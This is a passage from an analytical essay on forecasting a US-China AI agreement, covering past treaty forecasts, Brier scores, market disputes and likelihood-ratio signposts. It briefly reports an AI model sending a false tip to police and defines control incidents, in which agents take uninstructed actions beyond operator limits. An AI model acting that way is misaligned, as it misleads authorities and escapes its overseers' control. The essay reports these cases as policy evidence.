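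The record of large prediction markets also covers mostly short periods. Asterisk (2026) examined 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could be useful to somebody, measuring accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Kalshi and Polymarket had too few questions in common with Metaculus and Manifold to show which approach was more accurate. The article's author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets. The article's longest horizon, 90 days, is far shorter than the years left on most AI treaty questions.

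### Iran, New START and the pandemic treaty

In 2018, the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. As a candidate, Joe Biden promised to rejoin if Iran complied. On 1 June 2021, 257 forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the United States return to compliance* (2020) gave a 56% chance that the United States would meet its obligations again by the end of the year, but it did not.

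The last forecasts on Metaculus look better, but they benefit from everything people had learned by then. *Will the US rejoin the Iran Nuclear Deal before 2022?* ended at 20%, and *Will the US rejoin the Iran Nuclear Deal before 2023?* ended at 30%. The baseline score, which averages over the life of a question, was only 7.6 for the 2022 deadline, the same as a constant forecast of 47% would have scored.

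The difference is even larger for the pandemic treaty. Metaculus' *Will at least 10 countries ratify a new international treaty* (2022) covered ratifications before 2025. Forecasters ended at 0.2%, which was nearly perfect, but their baseline score of 28.4 matches that of a steady 39% forecast. Negotiators didn't adopt the Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, so forecasters must have been far too optimistic for much of the time the question was open.

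Several forecasting questions concerned New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States* (2018) ended with a 1% chance that arms control talks would begin before October 2019, and none did. A similar question with a deadline a year later (Good Judgment Open, 2020) had 268 forecasters and a final probability of 40%. It resolved Yes on 22 June 2020.

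By 29 November 2020, after Biden won the presidential election, 53 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the New START nuclear arms control agreement be extended or replaced* (2020) gave a 70% chance that the treaty would survive its expiry date in February. Russia and the United States agreed the extension by exchanging notes on 26 January 2021, according to Russian Forces' *Life after New START*. Good Judgment Open's *Will the New START treaty be extended by Russia and the U.S* (2021) correctly closed at 100% a week later, but the extension had already been agreed by then.

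The end of New START was harder to predict. Metaculus forecasters gave a final 1% chance that Russia would leave the treaty before 2023 (AlyssaStevens, 2022, *Will Russia withdraw from the New START arms control treaty*). Russia stayed, but it suspended its participation in February 2023. In October 2025, 71 Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that the treaty would be renewed until at least February 2027. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing the limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

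| Event | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US complies with Iran deal by end of 2021 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 56% | 1 June 2021 | 257 | No | 0.31 |
| US rejoins Iran deal before 2022 (Metaculus) | 20% | Not shown | 165 | No | 0.04 |
| US rejoins Iran deal before 2023 (Metaculus) | 30% | Not shown | 60 | No | 0.09 |
| Arms talks begin before October 2019 (Good Judgment Open) | 1% | 1 October 2019 | Not shown | No | 0.0001 |
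| Arms talks begin before October 2020 (Good Judgment Open) | 40% | 22 June 2020 | 268 | Yes | 0.36 |
| New START extended or replaced by February 2021 (Metaculus) | 70% | 29 November 2020 | 53 | Yes | 0.09 |
| New START extended by February 2021 (Good Judgment Open) | 100% | 3 February 2021 | 114 | Yes | 0 |
| Russia leaves New START before 2023 (AlyssaStevens) | 1% | 31 December 2022 | 255 | No | 0.0001 |
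| New START renewed until February 2027 (AlyssaStevens) | 45% | October 2025 | 71 | Expired | 0.20 if No |
| Ten countries ratify pandemic treaty before 2025 (Metaculus) | 0.2% | 31 December 2024 | 174 | No | 0.000004 |

Four of these forecasts (56%, 40%, 70% and 45%) are known to have been made at least two months before the deadline. Their average Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Always predicting that governments would do nothing new would have scored much worse, at 0.50, because it would have missed both the 2020 talks and the extension. The sample is tiny and covers only two subjects, but it doesn't suggest that crowds predict diplomacy well several months ahead.

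The plastics treaty can be compared with an official target date rather than a probability forecast. In 2022, governments set out to finish negotiating it by the end of 2024. The Busan session that was supposed to complete the text ended without agreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 November* (2024). An August 2025 session, which many delegates had hoped would be the last, also ended without agreement, as IISD's *Compromise eludes negotiators leaving plastic treaty in the balance* reported. When governments met again in February 2026, they planned only to elect a new chair, according to IISD's *INC-5.3*. As a forecast, the target was at least a year too early.

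Fewer forecasts of US-China trade deals can be scored, because the bid-ask spread on Polymarket's May 2026 tariff contract was too wide to give a usable probability.

### What a crowd cannot know

Forecasters can follow a negotiation closely and still fail to predict whether governments will accept the result. By March 2022, eight rounds of talks in Vienna had produced a nearly final text on restoring the Iran nuclear deal, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. In August, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, announced a final text. The United States Institute of Peace records his warning that behind every paragraph lay "a political decision that needs to be taken in the capitals", but the governments never took those decisions.

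When an agreement depends on one or two leaders, a change of mind can undo months of progress. In early May 2019, American and Chinese negotiators appeared close to a trade deal. Trump then announced higher tariffs, accusing China of going back on its commitments, and the two countries didn't sign a limited deal until January 2020. His remarks on New START also shifted. In October 2025, he said that Russia's offer sounded "like a good idea", but by January 2026 he said "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

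If leaders haven't decided, even a perfectly informed forecaster can't know the outcome. For events that really have a 40% chance, the best possible average Brier score is 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. The poor scores on Iran and New START may therefore reflect undecided governments more than bad judgement.

Secrecy is a different problem, because someone knows the outcome but most forecasters don't. *Mantic Monday*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an anonymous trader bet $32,000 that it would happen. Nobody has established whether the trader had inside information. If an official who knew about a secret AI deal bet on it, the market price would become more accurate, but probably only days before the announcement, which would be too late to help someone planning years ahead.

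Crowds can still do better than prominent experts. Asterisk recounts that in June 2025, when Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea. Prediction markets gave a 58% chance of a strike that week, and it later emerged that seven American bombers were already on their way. One success is weak evidence, and Asterisk also describes a serious error on Kalshi, where traders gave a 3% chance that German COVID cases would exceed a level they passed a week later. The tournament results are better evidence for crowds because they cover hundreds of questions chosen in advance.

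### Ten treaties that don't happen

Even the best crowd is hard to evaluate on unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten proposed treaties a 9% chance and another gives each of them 3%. If the treaties are independent and 9% is right, the chance that none of them happens is

0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the 3% forecast is right, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. That is less than twice the chance under the higher forecast. Someone who initially found both forecasters equally credible should end up about 65% confident in the one who said 3%.

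The Brier scores are no more decisive:

| | One treaty fails | One treaty happens |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 9% | 0.0081 | 0.8281 |
| Forecast of 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 |
| Advantage | 0.0072 to the lower forecast | 0.1128 to the higher forecast |

A single treaty outweighs nearly 16 questions that end without one, so the ranking of the two forecasters over ten questions depends entirely on whether any treaty happens. The evidence would favour the 3% forecaster by 20 to 1 only after 47 questions in a row ended without a treaty.

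No one has 47 independent questions about AI treaties, and collecting that many would take a long time. Questions about a US-China cap on training, a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence mostly depend on the same two governments, so they will tend to resolve No together.

Forecasters could gather more evidence of their accuracy by asking about smaller steps, such as whether the AI dialogue will hold another session by a certain date. These questions resolve sooner, some with a yes and some with a no. But accuracy on them might not carry over to forecasts of a substantive agreement, since a person can be good at predicting meetings without being good at predicting concessions.

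### When people dispute the outcome

A forecast can also score badly because whoever judges the outcome makes a surprising decision. In early 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal giving the United States access to its minerals. The two countries seemed to agree in February, but the deal fell apart.

Polymarket settles disputes through a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. Voters on the losing side lose some of their UMA to the winners, so everyone has a reason to vote with the expected majority. This usually favours the true answer. In March, however, traders who had bet on Yes called for a vote when few people were paying attention, and argued that the February deal had counted. Two minutes before the vote closed, a Polymarket employee recommended No. Once it was clear Yes would win anyway, the company changed its recommendation, and the final vote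 was 99% Yes. Astral Codex Ten calls this a true breakdown of the system, unlike most disputes, which come from ambiguous rules.

Such errors matter most when the event is unlikely. Suppose an AI treaty has a 3% chance, and there is also a 3% chance that the market will wrongly resolve Yes if no treaty happens. The chance of a Yes is then

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.06

A trader who understood both risks would pay six cents for a contract on an event with a 3% chance, so readers would see a probability of 6%, twice the true one.

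Rules can also change while a question is open. Good Judgment Open added a note to *Before 1 January 2022, will the U.S. officially rejoin the JCPOA?* (2021) in June 2021, four months after the question opened, specifying that rejoining the Iran deal on revised terms would count. In February 2022, it added a note to a later version specifying that if rejoining required congressional approval, it wouldn't count until Congress approved. Both notes were sensible, but people who had forecast earlier may have had a different event in mind.

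An AI agreement could easily produce a dispute of this kind. In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a framework that extended a ceasefire but left the nuclear terms for later talks. PredictSix's *Will Iran and US announce by 6/19 that they have agreed* (2026), a question on a small prediction site, resolved No because there was no agreement on the nuclear issues. If Trump and Xi signed a one-page statement promising "joint guardrails" and left the limits to a working group, the same reasoning would resolve a question about an AI agreement to No, but many traders would probably argue for Yes.

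### AI forecasters

By the middle of 2026, AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. These systems are usually ordinary language models with added software that guides them through research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. During the summer tournament, one of Preseen's systems was in fortieth place, though two other AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Only two of the leading humans had repeated their success, so luck plays a large part in a single season.

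Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus' scale in July 2026, compared with 36 for the site's professional forecasters. The 31 comes from extending a trend and adding nine months of progress to account for specialised software, not from a direct measurement. Some companies report larger successes. One says it turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which would show that its system found many mispriced bets but not that it can predict a treaty.

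Predictions differ on how much AI forecasting systems can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Metaculus users, however, gave a 95% chance that an AI would win one of the site's tournaments before 2030.

Alexander asked two forecasting systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He does not mention a deadline. Because it includes this enforcement, the treaty has much stricter requirements than the frontier limit that Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance. The two systems' forecasts aren't fully independent, since such systems tend to rely on similar models and read the same websites.

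Alexander was not persuaded, because he thinks such a treaty is not the kind of question these systems have been shown to forecast well. He also noted that AI specialists have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. He has a stake in the answer, as he helped write *AI 2040* and says his movement has put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. But AI forecasters can't yet have a record on questions that take five years to resolve. FutureSearch says it was the first to put them into a prediction market, in January 2024. Researchers can't easily fill the gap by testing today's models on old treaties, because the models' training data includes how those negotiations ended.

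## Signposts that should change a forecast

A signpost is an observable event that a forecaster has decided in advance should raise or lower a forecast. Nobody seems to have published a list of signposts for a US-China AI agreement. Specialists interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen summit came closest. They would have called the November AI talks a success if the two sides had exchanged information about recent incidents, safety practices and how they see the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation "the low-hanging fruit". Such an exchange is a fair test of a dialogue, but it should barely change a forecast of an agreement, because two governments that will never limit AI could easily have the same conversation.

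### How far to move

The strength of a piece of evidence *E* is its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if an agreement is coming with how probable it is if none is:

Likelihood ratio = P(*E* given an agreement) / P(*E* given no agreement)

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. To update this figure, a forecaster first turns it into odds of 9 to 91, or about 0.099. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio and divides the result by one plus itself to get back to a probability. If the evidence is twice as likely on the path to an agreement, the odds become 0.198, and

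0.198 / 1.198 ≈ 16.5%

If the evidence is half as likely on that path, the odds become 0.049 and the probability falls to about 4.7%.

The same update can be done with counts. Out of 100 possible futures, nine contain an agreement. Suppose an event happens in six of those nine and in about 30 of the other 91. Once it has happened, about 36 futures remain, and six of them, or about one in six, contain an agreement.

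How much a signpost should change a forecast depends on the ratio between how likely it is if an agreement is coming and how likely it is if one isn't. Trump and Xi would almost certainly meet several times before signing anything, but they would probably also meet if they never signed anything, so the ratio for another summit is close to 1 and it should barely change the forecast.

By late November, the passing of time alone would have lowered the 9% to about 7%, but these examples start from 9% to isolate the effect of the evidence.

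### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is about as easy for a government that doesn't mean it as for one that does, while a costly signal is much harder to send for a government that doesn't intend to follow through. A high price alone doesn't make an action a costly signal. A new data centre costs billions, but a government could want one whether or not it planned to accept limits.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can accept a loss up front, for example by letting foreign inspectors see inside a data centre, or it can tie its hands by making a promise so public and specific that breaking it would be embarrassing. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" does little to tie his hands, because he didn't say what the guardrails were and nobody could show that he had broken them.

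Some costly actions have two plausible explanations. On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, many of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the controls could be expensive because they could make it harder for Chinese companies to publish their models, which is how they have won users around the world. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The licences are still a proposal, but companies already have to register transfers abroad.

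China may be accepting a commercial cost to build the register of large models that a cap on training would need, or it may be keeping valuable technology from its rival, as it has done with rare earths. Both explanations are reasonable, so the likelihood ratio should be close to 1 despite the cost.

### Twelve signposts

The ratios in the next table are based on judgement. Each applies to the 9% chance of a frontier limit before 2029, and the figure in brackets is the revised chance if only that event happened. Most windows close by the end of 2027 to leave time for an agreement before 2029.

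| Signpost and threshold | Window | Direction and ratio | Reason for the strength | What could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments publish one identical text that forbids a specific use of AI | By 30 June 2027 | Up, 3 (23%) | Each ties its hands on the same words | Two separate texts, as in September |
| Each names a lead negotiator and technical staff, with a mandate to discuss limits | By 31 March 2027 | Up, 1.5 (13%) | Neither has an obvious body for the job | New titles for trade officials |
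| Both confirm contact points and a completed test of the incident channel | By 31 March 2027 | Up, 1.33 (12%) | Useful even to governments that reject limits | An announcement without a test |
| Neither confirms a second session of the AI dialogue | By 31 March 2027 | Down, 0.6 (6%) | A meeting is far easier than a limit | A session held in secret |
| The trade truce lapses and either side restores suspended tariffs | From 10 January 2027 | Down, 0.5 (5%) | The same officials run both sets of talks | A gap of a few days before an extension |
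| A US law makes developers report serious incidents, including during tests | By the end of 2027 | Up, 1.5 (13%) | The channel needs it, and Trump would have accepted a duty on companies | Voluntary guidance, or a law that exempts tests |
| Inspectors from each country check a declared fact at a data centre in the other | By the end of 2027 | Up, 5 (33%) | It exposes secrets and has little use without a limit | An exchange of tips on testing models |
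| Congress permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips to China | By 31 January 2027 | Down, 0.7 (6%) | China may retaliate, though a ban also creates leverage | A ban with broad waivers |
| The White House proposes, in writing, a limit that also binds US companies | By the end of 2027 | Up, 3 (23%) | It reverses Trump's position | "Guardrails" with no content |
| Beijing offers foreign inspection of its own AI data centres | By the end of 2027 | Up, 2 (17%) | It would give up secrecy, but may expect a refusal | A guided tour |
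| Leading developers in both countries delay models for three months and support a law requiring rivals to do the same | By the end of 2027 | Up, 1.5 (13%) | They lose revenue and remove an objection to limits | A delay for technical reasons |
| An AI accident harms both countries, and neither blames the other | Before 2029 | Up, 2 (17%) | A shared fear, though the incidents of 2026 led only to talks | A deliberate attack that looks like an accident |

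The text listed in the table is a signpost because it would cover something narrower than frontier AI development, such as AI control of nuclear launches. If the two governments published a text limiting frontier AI development itself, that would be the agreement being forecast.

It is informative when governments name negotiators, because responsibility for AI is scattered across agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that at least nine American bodies have a role in frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or discussing risks with other countries. China has a similar problem, and in both countries the people who know how to test models often lack the authority to make decisions.

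### Reporting laws and bills in Congress

Paul Triolo said a channel would work only if both governments first made their own companies report serious incidents. China partly meets this condition. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Further Chinese rules would be weak evidence that an agreement is closer, since China regulates AI companies even with no treaty in view. An American reporting law would be stronger evidence because it would be more surprising.

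The United States has moved in that direction without passing one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance, which defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. This definition could help the two governments settle when to notify each other.

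A bill's introduction is weak evidence because most bills never become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even a law could miss the incidents that matter. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so companies might not have to report a similar one.

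A channel between governments that relies on companies for news also can't pass that news on before the companies report it. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company did not notice until late September.

The new Congress could move the forecast in both directions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections. If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, at least 11 of them from Republicans. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That level of concern should help reporting laws pass, but it is weak evidence about the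 chances of a deal with China.

The leaders of both parties in the US House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China. Another, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this is likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. The same lawmakers could therefore pass the domestic law that an incident channel needs, along with chip restrictions that give China a reason to stop using the channel.

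Trump's position is easier to test. His executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine advanced models before release, but explicitly rules out using that framework for mandatory licensing. A bill introduced on 10 November would make such reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Trump signed it, he would be accepting a real constraint on American companies, as any agreement with China would also require.

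### Trials and company promises

A joint trial deserves the highest ratio in the table only if it tests compliance. The exchange Bessent has described, on ways to test models before release, would not do that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, while withholding their prompts for extracting sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of fields like biology. These discussions would make models safer but would not show whether either country could catch the other cheating. Inspectors would begin to show that if they counted the chips in one building in each country, even an unimportant one.

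Company support for regulation needs similarly careful interpretation. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which the largest developers would report major incidents and accept regular outside reviews. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would also override some state laws, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge of a specific near-term danger. A company might propose this bill because it is worried about AI, or because it wants to replace several strict regulators with one mild one.

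Delaying a model is more convincing because the company loses money. Forecasters once thought such a step very unlikely. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three would pause all its largest training runs for safety reasons before 2026. But even a surprising delay may not be strong evidence for a treaty, because a company may slow down to protect itself from lawsuits, and governments may then see less need to act.

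### When an expected event doesn't happen

If an event would raise a forecast, its absence must lower it, at least slightly. Otherwise the forecast could only ever go up, which would mean it had been too low from the start. The ratio for an absence is

(1 − P(*E* given an agreement)) / (1 − P(*E* given no agreement))

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that Trump and Xi were due to work out the details of the incident channel that day. No details followed. Suppose there was a 50% chance of seeing them by late November if an agreement was coming, and a 35% chance if not. The likelihood ratio for their absence is then 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77, which lowers a 9% forecast to about 7%.

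The Board of Trade's timeline suggests how long to wait for the AI channel agreed in late September. Trump and Xi agreed to create the Board in May, and it first met six months later, on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported. At the same pace, the AI channel would start work in late March 2027, so the table uses that deadline. If the chance of a working channel by then is 80% when an agreement is coming and 60% when one is not, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5. Its absence would then lower a 9% forecast to 4.7%, while a working channel would raise it only to about 12%.

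A forecast should change much less when an unlikely event doesn't happen. For example, a joint inspection trial might have a 2.5% chance of happening in December if countries are on the path to an agreement, and a 0.5% chance if they aren't. Seeing a trial would then be strong evidence that they are, but a December without one would lower the forecast only from 9% to 8.8%.

### Several signposts with one cause

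Multiplying ratios is correct only if each event adds new evidence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September session on AI took place within the trade consultations. Suppose that in early 2027 the governments extend the truce and hold another AI session, and each event alone has a ratio of 2. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 4 and a forecast of 28%. But if better relations caused both, the session was likely anyway once the truce was extended, so the combined ratio should be less than 4.

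The forecaster should therefore estimate how much more likely the session is if an agreement is coming than if it isn't, given that the truce has been extended. If those probabilities are 90% and 75%, the session multiplies the odds of an agreement by only 1.2, and the forecast rises to 19%.

News coverage creates the same problem. AsiaOne, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* and an article by Frudd (2026) all reported the understanding on military AI, but all three rely on one interview with Bessent and should count as one source. Likewise, someone who lowers the forecast from 9% to 7% because months have passed without an agreement shouldn't lower it again because the November summit did not produce one.

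### Autumn 2026, read two ways

The next table groups the events of September to November by cause and gives the ratios that two reasonable readers might choose.

| Evidence | Hopeful reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, agreement on an incident channel and longer trade truce | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Trump's and Bessent's remarks on 19 and 20 November | 1.5 | 1 |
| No published details of the channel | 0.9 | 0.7 |
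| New American and Chinese export controls | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Democratic majorities in Congress | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 | 0.49 |
| 9% becomes | 21% | 5% |

The September promises were fairly weak commitments, since either government could let the dialogue lapse without giving up anything. They were slightly stronger than a speech because both governments put them in writing. Optimists also see in them a habit of talking that an agreement would need, but skeptics think two governments that wanted calm trade relations would have made the same promises.

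The November remarks involved even less commitment. Optimists stress that Trump had long resisted rules for AI, so even vague support for "guardrails" was a change of position. He also told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Sceptics reply that in the same interview he rejected any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. In September, the US defence secretary had announced plans for a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Frudd.

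The export controls put more at risk than any other action of the season. The American rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The United States risked spoiling the summit to keep its lead, and China had threatened countermeasures. Sceptics see this as evidence that Washington values its lead most. Optimists point out that Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits before the trip, and they give China's new register some credit.

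Optimists expect Congress to pass reporting laws, while skeptics expect it to pass chip bans and leave the president less room to make concessions. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably already reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Beijing no longer knew who to talk to in Washington.

The doubtful reader has the better case on the November remarks, since a president who wanted only a successful summit could also have made them. But a ratio of 0.7 seems too low for the export controls, because rivals often build up their strength while they negotiate. For example, the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, during the SALT I talks. Ratios of 1.2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, in the order of the table, would leave the forecast almost unchanged, at about 8.6%.

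If the two readers use the same ratio for each later signpost, both forecasts will rise or fall, but the hopeful reader's odds will stay about five and a half times as high as the doubtful reader's until an agreement arrives or the deadline passes. To narrow the gap sooner, they would have to argue about the individual ratios, ideally starting with the export controls, where they differ most.
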